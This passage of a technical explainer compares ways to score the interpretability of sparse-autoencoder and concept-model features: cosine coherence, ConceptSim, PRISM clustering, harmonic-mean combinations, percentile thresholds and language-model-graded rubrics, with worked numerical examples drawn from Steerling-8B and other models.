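The study also tested reliability. Computing cosine twice on the same text gives the same answer, so the more informative test is whether the score survives a change of text. Li and colleagues split their data into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which for *J* batches is

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{all}} - \sum_{j} \sigma^2_j}{\sigma^2_{\text{all}}}$$

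where $\sigma^2_j$ is the variance of the concepts' scores in batch *j* and $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of their totals over all batches. If two batches each have a variance of 1 and agree perfectly, the totals have a variance of 4 and α is 1. If the batches are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 2 and α is 0. Input cosine reached 0.97, while UCI and UMass fell below the conventional minimum of 0.9, and Li and colleagues dropped them. In a layer of GPT-2, however, input cosine itself reached only 0.85. Output cosine scored 1.00 everywhere, as it must, because the output list does not depend on the text.

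Cosine and distance had a τ of 0.50 on the input side and 0.38 on the output side. This is evidence of convergent validity, although the agreement is moderate for two functions of the same embeddings. Readability had a τ of at most 0.30 with measures of how much perturbing the concept changes the model's output, which is evidence of discriminant validity. Input cosine and output cosine were almost unrelated (τ = 0.06), so a readable list on one side is hardly any evidence of a readable list on the other.

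One SAE feature fired on "north", "west", "east", "South" and similar words. Among the 200 concepts, it ranked first by input cosine and 172nd by UCI. A passage that mentions one compass direction often doesn't need to mention another, so these words rarely co-occur despite being closely related.

### ConceptSim and the weight of rare concepts

A token on its own can be ambiguous, and some concepts concern whole sentences. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, therefore apply average cosine to the sentences on which a concept fires. Their score, ConceptSim, starts from a concept's activation on every sentence of a test set. Many activations are small but not quite zero, so the method splits them into a low and a high group at the point that leaves the least variance within the groups. It keeps the $N_j$ sentences in concept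 *j*'s high group and embeds each sentence *s* as *e*(*s*), using a separate sentence encoder. The score is

$$\text{ConceptSim}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{N_j}{2}} \sum_{i<i'} \cos\big(e(s_i), e(s_{i'})\big)$$

To score a whole set of concepts, Le Bail and colleagues average these values, weighting each by its number of sentence pairs, $\binom{N_j}{2}$. Suppose one concept fires on three near-identical sentences and scores 0.9, while another fires on 100 assorted sentences and scores 0.2. The plain average is 0.55, but the first concept has 3 pairs and the second has 4,950, so the weighted average is 0.20. Le Bail and colleagues chose these weights to prevent a handful of rare concepts from making a poor set look good. However, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sentences. A concept that fires on 1,000 sentences counts about a hundred times as much as one that fires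 on 100, so a few very common concepts can determine the result.

Typical cosines differed a great deal between datasets, so Le Bail and colleagues standardised them by subtracting each dataset's mean cosine and dividing by the standard deviation. Their own method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a classifier and penalises features that fire on more than a tenth of the sentences. Across seven language models, sentences grouped by ClassifSAE's concepts were on average only 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations more alike than random pairs, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 for an ordinary SAE.

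Some of ClassifSAE's advantage may come from its features firing less often. They fired on 8 to 10 percent of sentences, while the ordinary SAE's features fired on 18 to 45 percent. Among the ordinary SAEs, scores were also lowest for the models whose features fired most often. If a feature fires on nearly half of a dataset, those sentences can hardly be much more alike than the dataset as a whole.

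### Two tight groups and one loose group

An average of cosines says nothing about how they are distributed. Take ten tokens in two tight groups of five, with a cosine of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups. Each group has 10 pairs, and 25 pairs cross between them, so the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.1}{45} = 0.41$$

A list of ten loosely related tokens, with a cosine of 0.41 for every pair, gets the same score, even though it contains one vague idea and the first list contains two clear ones.

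The same arithmetic can rank a muddled concept above a better one. Suppose again that related tokens have a cosine of 0.8 and unrelated ones 0.1. Negation Meets Commerce has 8 contractions and 10 words broadly about shopping, so 73 of its 153 pairs are related and it scores 0.43. Month Names, the better concept, has 12 months and 6 other tokens. If those 6 are unrelated to the months and to each other, only the 66 pairs of months are related and it scores 0.40.

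The two lists of ten tokens differ in the standard deviation of their cosines, which is 0.35 for the two tight groups and zero for the loose one. Finding the groups and reporting them separately is more informative. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) does this for the texts on which a feature fires. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top one percent of a feature's activations, embeds them with a sentence encoder and sorts them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, had clusters for quantities, time periods and indefinite articles, among others.

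PRISM also computes a polysemanticity score, the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions. Despite the name, a low score means the feature has several meanings. In a small study, seven people labelled the clusters of eight features and rated from 0 to 1 how well each feature's labels belonged together. For one neuron with several meanings, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. Kopf and colleagues report good agreement overall, but eight features are too few to show how often the score is wrong.

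The score is also an average of cosines, so it has the same ambiguity. Five descriptions that split into a group of three and a group of two, with cosines of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups as before, average 0.38. Five descriptions that are all loosely related, with a cosine of 0.38 for every pair, get the same score. Someone has to read the descriptions to tell the two cases apart.

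PRISM's descriptions vary in quality. Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts to fit each description, then measured how often such a text activated the feature more strongly than a random text did. A score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of a feature's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per neuron. The average PRISM description scored 0.65. Some of the gain must come from choosing the best of five after seeing the results. For SAE features in Gemma, even the best description scored slightly lower than the single one from another method, 0.54 against 0.58.

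Using more clusters improved the best description but made the average one worse, because it split patterns that belonged together. A fixed number of clusters can also miss meanings if a feature has more meanings than clusters. The procedure is simpler for short token lists, where one can cluster the tokens' embeddings and read the groups directly. Two clusters would probably be enough to separate the two meanings in Negation Meets Commerce.

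### Shared form, opposites and word fragments

A reasonable concept can score low on coherence because its tokens are not similar in meaning. British vs American English is an example, since "colour", "organise", "maths" and "catalogue" share little besides a regional convention. An embedding that captured only meaning would place "colour" next to "color" and far from "organise", so the list would score about as low as random words. NPMI with a ten-word window would probably be low too. It would rise with a window as long as a document, because British texts would contain several of the words, but Hoyle and colleagues point out that nobody has checked NPMI with such long windows against human judgement.

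One could test whether a set of embeddings encodes the British spelling convention by subtracting the vector for "color" from that for "colour", and the vector for "organize" from that for "organise", then computing the cosine between the two differences. A high cosine would mean that the vectors for both words change in a similar direction from American to British spelling. Averaging such cosines over many pairs of spellings would score the concept on the convention its tokens share.

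Open Parenthesis Variants is even harder for a score based on meaning. Software that prepares text for counting words often removes punctuation, which leaves NPMI undefined for these tokens, and a sentence encoder probably won't represent `(#` and `(~` in a useful way. Comparing the tokens' spelling would easily identify the concept. People seem to accept such concepts if asked to. Li and colleagues told their raters to give credit for shared grammar and form as well as shared meaning, so the 0.80 correlation on the output side reflects agreement with a broader judgement than similarity of meaning. They did not report how well cosine did on each kind of concept.

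The score can be too high when a list contains opposites. "Trust" and "distrust" appear in similar sentences, and embeddings learned from text tend to put such words close together. Liu and Deng print a list containing both words and "mistrust" that has an average cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.42 for a list of words like "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". This is fine if the concept is trust as a subject. But if someone wants to use the feature to make a model more trusting, they can't tell from the score that it promotes words for both trust and distrust.

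Fragments such as "exh", "EXC" and "eks" can also score well. Another of Liu and Deng's lists contains them along with variants of "ex", and its average cosine is 0.48, higher than that of the cold words. Sometimes a list of fragments makes sense in context. The output list of a compass feature in Li and colleagues' study included "ward", "bound", "side" and "ampton", which make sense only when "north" or "south" is put in front of them. Word counts from an ordinary corpus would not have shown this connection, since "ampton" is not a word. The feature was in the top tenth when Li and colleagues averaged its cosine ranks on the two sides.

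### Choosing the embeddings

Li and colleagues took their embeddings from the model they were studying, and Guide Labs computes its scores from Steerling-8B's own representations. This is practical because every token already has a vector and fragments need no special treatment. It also makes the test partly circular, because if the model represents two unrelated tokens as similar, the test will score them as similar too.

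There is a more direct link on the output side. Choosing the promoted tokens by their product with the concept's direction favours rows of the output matrix that point partly the same way. Suppose two rows each have a cosine of *a* with the direction. Their cosine with each other is

$$\cos(u, v) = a^2 + (1 - a^2)\cos(u', v')$$

where *u*′ and *v*′ are the parts of the two rows at right angles to the direction. If those parts are unrelated, the cosine is *a*². At *a* = 0.7 that gives 0.49, more than the two tight groups scored, even though the tokens have nothing in common except their response to this one direction.

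The effect is tiny for a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with evenly spread rows, the best of 100,000 tokens has a cosine of only about 0.07 with a random direction, which adds 0.005, so the selection doesn't make noise look coherent. But coherence computed from the output matrix rises with the strength of a concept's alignment with its tokens, which separation already partly measures. The problem also affects models such as Gemma 2 that use the same matrix for input embeddings and outputs.

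The human ratings weaken this objection. Li and colleagues' raters never saw the embeddings, and a purely circular score would not have agreed with them at 0.80. A second score from an outside encoder, like the one in ConceptSim, would still be a useful check. But outside encoders have weaknesses with single tokens, because they are trained mostly on sentences and may split a fragment differently from the model under study. An encoder that ignores capitals would also give "the" and "The" a cosine of 1, so a list made mostly of variants, such as The Definite Article Everywhere, would score high simply for repeating a word. Merging variants before scoring avoids this but leaves that concept with hardly any pairs to compare.

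### Coherence as overlap between directions

In sparse coding, the mathematical background to SAEs, "coherence" instead measures how much the directions in a dictionary overlap, regardless of tokens, and a high value is usually bad. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) defines mutual coherence as the largest absolute inner product between any two directions. For the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the inner products are 0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the mutual coherence is 0.8. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that one pair with high overlap can make a whole dictionary look redundant. It uses the Babel function instead, which adds up one direction's overlap with several others. In the example, the third vector's total overlap with the other two is 1.4.

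Two duplicate features for British spellings would have a mutual coherence of 1, however coherent their top tokens were. The two senses are related, though, because features with overlapping directions tend to have similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) grouped pairs of SAE features by the cosine between their decoder directions and found that the average similarity of their written explanations rose steadily with the cosine. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) use "coherent" in another sense, to describe a table of activations in which each feature fires on inputs that lie close together and each input activates features that lie close together.

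## Combining the scores into one number

Guide Labs combines separation, concentration and coherence into an analytical coherence score by taking their harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/\text{sep} + 1/\text{conc} + 1/\text{coh}}$$

Suppose one concept scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.4 on all three metrics. The reciprocals of the first concept's scores are 1.11, 1.11 and 10, so its harmonic mean is 3/12.22, or 0.25. The second concept's harmonic mean is 0.40, so it ranks higher. The arithmetic and geometric means both rank the first concept higher.

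| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Guide Labs' post on concepts does not explain why it uses a harmonic mean. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, published two days earlier, uses one to grade steering because it penalises methods that do well on one measure and poorly on another. The same reasoning applies to concepts. A direction that sharply promotes a few unrelated tokens is a poor concept, but an arithmetic mean would let its high separation and concentration make up for its low coherence.

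### The weakest score and the choice of scale

If the lowest of the three scores is *m*, the harmonic mean is at most 3*m*/(1 + 2*m*), even when the other two scores are perfect. For *m* = 0.1 this limit is 0.25, and the first concept is already close to it. Raising one of its high scores from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.002 to the mean, while raising its low score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the mean to 0.42.

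The total therefore depends mostly on the weakest score but doesn't show which one that is. A muddled concept like Negation Meets Commerce might get 0.25 because its tokens are unrelated, while a tidy word family might get the same total because it is large.

The harmonic mean also requires all three scores to be positive and on comparable scales. Separation in standard deviations has no upper limit, and an average cosine can be negative, so both have to be converted to a range from 0 to 1. The choice of conversion can change which concept ranks higher. Suppose concept X has separation and concentration scores of 0.4 each and an average cosine of 0.3, while concept Y has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With unconverted cosines, the harmonic mean is 0.36 for X and 0.23 for Y. An equally reasonable conversion adds 1 to each cosine and divides by 2, which gives cosine scores of 0.65 and 0.55 and harmonic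 means of 0.46 for X and 0.58 for Y. Guide Labs has not said which conversions it used.

A combined score is easy to misread without its scale. In Guide Labs' steering results, a language model graded 2,000 steered texts from 0 to 2, once for expressing the intended concept and once for quality. The harmonic mean was 0.997 out of a possible 2, equivalent to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guide Labs concludes that both scores remain high, but the average concept score was only 0.783 out of 2.

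### Known and discovered concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs computed the analytical coherence score for every concept in Steerling-8B. Scores for the known concepts centre on 0.35 to 0.45 and scores for the discovered ones on 0.20 to 0.30, with wide overlap. By the limit above, a discovered concept with a combined score of 0.25 must have at least one of its three component scores between 0.10 and 0.25, but it could be any of them.

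Guide Labs calls the difference modest, but that depends on how widely the scores vary within each group, which the company shows in a histogram but does not quantify. If both groups are roughly normal, with centres of 0.40 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.1, a randomly chosen known concept would outscore a randomly chosen discovered one 86 percent of the time. With standard deviations of 0.15, the figure would be 76 percent.

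The company suggests that the difference might come from the lack of curated supervision and not from a fundamental gap in quality. Its evidence is that a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. But both explanations could be true, since the lack of supervision could have made the discovered concepts worse. Supervision also could have improved the known concepts' promoted tokens only indirectly, since nothing in training tied those concepts to particular words.

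Other differences between the two groups, such as subject matter, could produce the same result. The discovered concepts have to cover whatever the known ones do not. Madsen and colleagues drew the known concepts from four domains (content, tone, demographics and alignment), which leave out much of grammar, punctuation and formatting. The discovered concepts that Guide Labs published cover some of these omissions, including modal verbs, closing parentheses, digits and code that begins with a tab. Such classes often have many members, which lowers concentration, and the members of some classes share little meaning for a cosine to detect.

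Another difference is the training objective, which compares only the sum of the discovered concepts with its target:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{u}_t - (h_t - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}_t$ is the known part at token *t* according to the annotations, and *n* is the number of tokens. Many directions can add up to the right vector even if none of them means anything on its own. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues allowed each token up to 128 discovered concepts in the final phase of training, compared with 32 known ones. This makes it easier for the model to spread one idea over several discovered concepts.

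The discovered directions are also more restricted than the known ones. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues store the discovered directions as the product of two smaller matrices. In the smaller models this product had rank 256, so all of the roughly 100,000 discovered directions were mixtures of the same 256 vectors. If Steerling-8B has a similar limit, its discovered concepts may be less able to promote one set of tokens without also promoting others. That would be a real difference in quality, but more supervision might not remove it.

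Finally, the discovered directions might be shorter. Guide Labs could test several of these explanations with data it already has. Shorter directions would lower a softmax-based concentration score without lowering coherence, whereas muddled concepts would lower coherence. Comparing known and discovered concepts that promote similar numbers of tokens would show how much of the gap comes from the size of their word families.

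Guide Labs also concludes that the model's discovered concepts are not filled with noise. The published examples support this, since a list of British spellings is unlikely to arise by chance. But the company has not published scores for random directions in either Steerling-8B or the three other models whose random neurons it used as examples of muddled lists.

A total of 0.25 is hard to interpret without such a baseline. The random direction in the earlier full-sized example had a separation of 3.8, or 0.38 after dividing by 10, and a concentration of 0.04. With an average cosine of 0.1, its total would be 0.08. Multiplying the logits by 1.5, which raises the concentration to 0.10, and converting the cosine to 0.55 would raise the same direction's total to 0.21, which is within the range where the discovered concepts centre.

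### Three tests instead of an average

Liu and Deng sort SAE features using only the model's weights. They call a feature semantic if it passes a test on each of three metrics, which they chose from 23 candidates. Some candidates measure how similar a feature's top tokens are, some measure how unevenly it distributes its logits, and others measure surface patterns such as shared prefixes, capitals and leading spaces. Liu and Deng computed the rank correlation between every pair of metrics on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and found groups of metrics that nearly duplicated each other. They kept three that correlated only moderately, with average correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 across layers.

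The first test is spelling similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two tokens is the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Liu and Deng divide it by the length of the longer token, subtract the result from 1 and average over all pairs of the top ten tokens. "Colour" becomes "color" with one deletion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second test is the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. The third test requires the softmax over the 100 highest logits to have low entropy.

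None of the three metrics has a natural cutoff, because their values form smooth distributions without a gap. After inspecting features by hand, Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the metric's median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, then applied the same cutoffs to every other layer. For Gemma-2-9B, a feature needs a spelling similarity of about 0.19, a cosine of 0.33 and an entropy no higher than 0.55.

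The entropy test is strict about the tokens a feature promotes. Two tokens with equal shares have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so a feature that promoted only "colour" and "favour", and promoted them equally, would fail. Month Names would also fail if it promoted the twelve months equally. The test is very lenient on the input side, where Liu and Deng compare a feature's encoder direction with the token embeddings. The cutoff for Gemma-2-9B is 4.60496, just below the entropy of 100 equal shares, 4.60517, so a feature can pass even if its top 100 tokens have almost equal shares.

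On the output side, an average of 24.0 percent of features per layer passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 percent did in Gemma-2-9B. These rates depend heavily on the cutoffs. At the layer that supplies the medians, half of the features pass each test by definition. If the tests were independent, 12.5 percent would pass all three, and if they were identical, 50 percent would. Liu and Deng also tried other percentiles, where a higher one makes all three tests stricter:

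| Percentile | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 40 | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| 60 | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| 75 | 9.9% | 10.0% |

The pattern across layers was much more stable. In both models, the pass rate was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Ranking the layers by pass rate gave nearly the same order at each percentile, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the order at the median. The study is therefore good evidence of where in the models such features are common, but it isn't good evidence that a quarter of all features are semantic.

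The rates are also a poor basis for comparing models, because each model has its own cutoffs. A feature with an average cosine of 0.2 passes the cosine test in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cutoff is only 0.09, but fails it in Gemma-2-9B. Adjusting the cutoffs makes sense because embeddings differ between models, but it also hides any real difference in quality at the layer used to set them.

The high agreement with a language model's labels (average kappa 0.83) covers only the clearest cases. Liu and Deng gave the grading model the top five tokens of features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. On the output side of Gemma-2-9B, the grader found 95 percent of the passing features coherent and 14 percent of the failing ones. The sample left out features that passed one or two tests, whose classification is most likely to change with the cutoffs, so the agreement is weak evidence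 that the cutoffs are in the right place.

Liu and Deng also tested whether passing features affect the model's predictions. They removed up to 100 of them per layer, one at a time, on the text that activated each most strongly. Depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1. Removing a failing feature that fired at the same place and had a direction of similar length changed that same logit by about 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favours the passing feature because it uses that feature's own top token. The change in predictions over the whole vocabulary, which avoids this bias, was also far larger for passing features. Some of that difference may come from stronger activation, since the text was chosen to activate the passing feature and Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations.

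A feature that fails may still be important to the model. In the Gemma models, failing features tended to have more influence on the next layer's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model uses. A feature can influence attention without promoting any recognisable set of tokens.

### Choosing an average, a threshold or a profile

Unlike a harmonic mean, percentile cutoffs depend only on the order of the features on each metric, so rescaling cosines to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't change which features pass. However, they ignore how far a score is from the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.3 on every score, a concept with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.29 fails, while one with three scores of 0.31 passes, even though the first has a higher harmonic mean (0.53 versus 0.31).

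A threshold is most useful for counting or filtering, for example to compare layers or to decide which features to send to a more expensive grader. Anyone who uses one should check that their conclusion holds over a range of cutoffs. A mean is better for ranking concepts when people have time to read only the best few hundred. The harmonic mean makes sense if a concept needs all three qualities, and the arithmetic mean if strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

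Separate scores are better than a single number for explaining a difference between groups or models. Madsen and colleagues report their four interpretability metrics separately. With the same computing power, larger models were better at detecting known concepts and keeping them independent of the discovered ones, while smaller models trained on more text were better at matching the promoted tokens of known concepts to their labels. The models' ranking by any average would therefore depend on how the four metrics were weighted.

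In the smaller models built like Steerling-8B, the final phase of training cut the independence loss to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value but barely changed the other three metrics. An average of all four might have shown an improvement, but not that nearly all of it came from the independence loss.

A profile is harder to use for individual concepts. Three scores for each of Steerling-8B's concepts would make about 400,000 numbers, so people would still need a mean or a threshold to decide which concepts to look at. They could then use the three scores for those concepts to see, for example, whether a low combined score came from unrelated tokens or from a large word family.

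## Criteria scored by a language model reading the top tokens

Formulas such as separation, concentration and coherence are poor at detecting that "colour", "maths" and "catalogue" are all British usage. A language model can detect this easily, so many researchers use one as a grader to rate a concept's top tokens against a rubric, which is a written criterion with a scale.

### What the grader sees and returns

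In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) studied crosscoders, which are SAEs that read from and write to several layers of a model at once. For each feature, they collected the top-activating tokens in order of strength and up to two passages of text, with 80 characters on either side of the activating token. They put these and the rubric into a fixed prompt, which they published in full. They sent it to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, which had to reply with two numbers between 0 and 1.

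The semantic score measures how strongly the tokens share a meaning. It is 1 for a clear category such as animal species or cooking verbs, 0.5 for a loose or partial theme, and 0 for no discernible theme. The surface score measures how strongly the tokens share a form, such as punctuation, digits or an "-ing" ending. The two scores are independent, so a list can be high or low on both. Demou and colleagues call a feature semantic if its semantic score is above 0.7 and its surface score is below 0.3, and a surface feature if the reverse holds.

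Small choices in the grading procedure can affect the grades. The prompt ended with a sample reply of 0.85 for meaning and 0.1 for form, which would count as a semantic feature. This sample might have biased the model's grades towards those numbers, and repeating the grading with the two scores swapped would show whether it did.

A more important choice is whether to show the grader a label. Demou and colleagues did not, but Guide Labs did when it graded Steerling-8B's concepts. For one concept, the grader received the name "Negation Meets Commerce" along with tokens such as "hasn", "stores" and "delicious". A name like that suggests how to interpret the list, so the grade partly reflects how good the name is.

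### Rubrics for the concept itself

Guide Labs' main rating of this kind is crispness, which scores how specific and well-bounded a concept is from 0 to 10. The company's post does not name the grader, give the prompt or explain what separates a 6 from an 8.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, use a rubric that does explain its grades. They compare SAEs for DINOv2, an image model. For each feature, they take the seven images that activate it most and place each one beside a copy with the active region in red. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, describes the highlighted regions in a few words. It then rates their monosemanticity, or how consistently they show the same thing:

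| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| 10 | one clear concept that fits all seven images |
| 8–9 | one clear concept, with a single near miss |
| 6–7 | one concept in most images; the rest unrelated or ambiguous |
| 4–5 | about half the images share a concept, or there are two groups of similar size |
| 2–3 | a loose resemblance, or three or more groups |
| 1 | nothing in common |

Most of these grades depend on counting, so a person with the same seven images could check them. The description helps by showing which concept the grader used. A second rating, map quality, measures how completely and tightly the red region covers the object. The grader rates this against its own description, so it could give a high score to a feature it misidentified.

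The grader did not know which SAE a feature came from, and no batch contained both SAEs' features for the same class. On COCO-Stuff, an image collection with 171 labelled classes, a new SAE that takes neighbouring image regions into account scored between 0.14 and 0.73 points higher on monosemanticity than the standard kind, depending on the variant. Nearly every feature was rated only once, though two were rated twice by accident and got the same scores both times. If repeated ratings of a feature varied by about one point, that variation alone would give the difference between two averages of 171 ratings a standard error of 0.11, so the smallest gain could be noise. Mencattini and colleagues also graded only each SAE's best feature for each class, so the scores do not describe typical features.

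Demou and colleagues used their two scores to compare standard crosscoders with a new design, the fmxcoder, which ties the layers' weights together and hides random layers during training. Each dictionary had 16,384 features.

| Model | Standard: semantic | Standard: surface | Standard: neither | New: semantic | New: surface | New: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 81% | 2,045 | 5,934 | 51% |
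| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 80% | 1,324 | 9,074 | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 45% | 1,195 | 8,925 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 | 6,624 | 57% | 3,319 | 4,153 | 54% |

The new design produced 3 to 13 times as many semantic features. The comparison rests on one training run per model and design, but the direction is the same in all four models. The absolute counts are less informative, because a large share of features fall into neither category. Some of these are presumably muddled, while others may just miss a cut-off or score high on both scales. A list of modal verbs such as "might", "could" and "should" shares both a grammatical role and a meaning, so a grader might reasonably give it 0.8 and 0.6, which puts it in neither category. Demou and colleagues say that this distinction is subtle and that cheap graders such as GPT-4o-mini do not always make it reliably. (Their "functional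 coherence" is a different measure, of how many layers a feature depends on.)

Madsen and colleagues used a coherence rating before training to decide which concepts Steerling-8B would learn. In Atlas, their annotation system, a language model attached short tags to passages of text, and software grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. From each cluster they took core tags (the closest to its centre), random tags and edge tags (the farthest), in sets of ten. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, rated the semantic coherence of each set from 1 to 10.

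A cluster survived if it scored at least 9 for its core, 8 for its random tags and 7 for its edge. About 17,000 clusters failed, and later steps merged the remaining 63,000 or so into the 33,606 content concepts in the library. The same Mistral model wrote the tags, scored the clusters and named the survivors, so a connection that only Mistral detects could pass all three steps. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people.

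### Rubrics for the label

A language model can grade a label in much the same way. In 2024, Anthropic had its model Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how specifically a feature's description matched the text on which the feature fired. Madsen and colleagues apply the idea to promoted tokens in their known concept alignment metric. A language model receives a concept's label, one-sentence description and promoted tokens, and rates the match from 1 (no relationship) to 5 (the tokens unambiguously represent the named concept). The metric is the average rating over a random sample of known concepts.

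An average of 3 could mean that every concept matches its label moderately well, or that half match perfectly and half not at all. Some concepts also have few words specific to them. In FineWeb Atlas, an annotated dataset that Guide Labs released in March 2026, the tone "matter-of-fact" applies to 84 percent of passages, but it is hard to name 18 words that express it. A low rating for such a concept would not show that the model had failed to learn it.

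Madsen and colleagues measured alignment in models trained with amounts of computing power that spanned three orders of magnitude. It rose with computing power both in models that predict the next token and in models that, like Steerling-8B, fill in hidden tokens. They fitted the curve

$$m(C) = e - A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where *m* is the average rating, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *e* is the level that the rating would approach with unlimited computing power. A straight line would eventually predict ratings above 5, but this curve cannot exceed *e*. Suppose *e* is 5, β is 0.1, and a small model has a rating of 2. With *C* measured in units of that model's computing power, *A* is 3. A thousand times as much computing power halves the gap, since $1000^{-0.1}$ is about 0.5, and the rating rises to 3.5.

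Across the four interpretability metrics and both types of model, these curves explain between 49 and 75 percent of the variation (*R*²). The curve predicts the same rating for all models with the same computing power, and treats any difference between larger models and those trained on more text as noise. Madsen and colleagues therefore also fitted a version with separate terms for the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

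$$m(P, D) = e - \left(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\right)$$

The upward trend is more trustworthy than any single rating. A grader that rated every model half a point too high would raise the whole curve without changing its slope, except near the top of the scale, where ratings are capped at 5. But the same error would directly affect a claim that a model's concepts match their labels well.

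Madsen and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the Atlas labels applied to passages of text, and they counted a rating of 2 or more as a success. The trained annotator's labels for new passages had an average rating of 2.94, and 95.5 percent of passages averaged at least 2. The success rate is high mostly because the threshold is lenient. They chose that threshold because a label only had to be minimally present.

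### Usefulness and controversiality

Guide Labs' other two ratings, also from 0 to 10, are more about people's interests than about what the network has learned. Usefulness estimates whether a person would care about controlling the concept while the model runs. Controversiality indicates whether the concept involves sensitive or divisive subjects.

The answer to the usefulness question depends on the person. Someone building a coding assistant might want to control Open Parenthesis Variants, but a novelist probably wouldn't. The top tokens are also weak evidence of what controlling a concept would do. Guide Labs suppressed a concept called Person-Role Nouns in a June 2026 demonstration of its chat product, Clarity, and the model's description of a computer scientist changed from male to gender-neutral. Few people would predict that use from a list of nouns. A more direct test would be to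 steer the model with a sample of concepts and ask users whether the results helped them.

A model can represent a divisive subject well or badly, so controversiality does not measure quality. Scores for both known and discovered concepts are mostly between 0 and 2, and Guide Labs concludes that neither group captures sensitive topics disproportionately. But the few concepts with high scores matter most to someone auditing a model for harmful behaviour, and they are hard to see in a histogram. If 1% of discovered concepts scored above 8, that would be about 1,000 concepts. Among the 33,732 known labels, only 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 to categories relevant to alignment.

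### Four concepts under three rubrics

The next table applies three of these rubrics to the example concepts from Steerling-8B. The grades are illustrative and follow the wording of each rubric, except that promoted tokens replace images or top-activating tokens.

| Concept | Monosemanticity (1–10) | Semantic / surface (0–1) | Label alignment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Parenthesis Variants | 10 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 5 |
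| British vs American English | 9 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 4 |
| Month Names | 7 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 4 |
| Negation Meets Commerce | 4 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 5 |

Open Parenthesis Variants has the highest monosemanticity and the lowest semantic score. All 18 of its tokens fit one idea, but that idea is a character rather than a meaning. The cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3 classify only Month Names as semantic, although a third of its tokens are not months. British vs American English and Negation Meets Commerce fall into neither category, so the cut-offs do not distinguish a good concept from a muddled one. The semantic score might still be preferable for searching a model for topics, but monosemanticity is better for checking whether each feature does one thing.

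"Negation Meets Commerce" gets the top score for label alignment because the name covers both halves of the list. Its crispness score depends on the grader, who might see two unrelated groups and give it a 3, or accept the label as the definition of a specific if odd category and give it a 7. Neither grade is wrong when no published rubric covers mixed lists.

### Why crispness is the same for known and discovered concepts

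Known concepts in Steerling-8B have higher analytical coherence scores than discovered ones, but the two groups have similar scores for crispness, which cluster tightly around 7 to 8, and usefulness, which peak around 5 to 7. Guide Labs calls the discovered concepts "maybe similarly crisp". The similarity is a little surprising because the known content concepts had already passed the Atlas coherence filter. However, that filter graded tags for passages of text, not the tokens that the trained model promotes, so the advantage of passing it may not have carried over.

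One explanation is that the two groups are equally crisp, and a grader correctly rates classes such as modal verbs and parentheses as clear ideas even though they get lower analytical scores.

Alternatively, the grader may compress the scale by giving nearly every passable concept a 7 or an 8. Suppose the known concepts average 8 on an ideal scale and the discovered ones 5, but the grader's mark is 6 plus a fifth of the ideal score. The averages become 7.6 and 7.0, so a difference of three points shrinks to 0.6, which would be easy to miss in two overlapping histograms.

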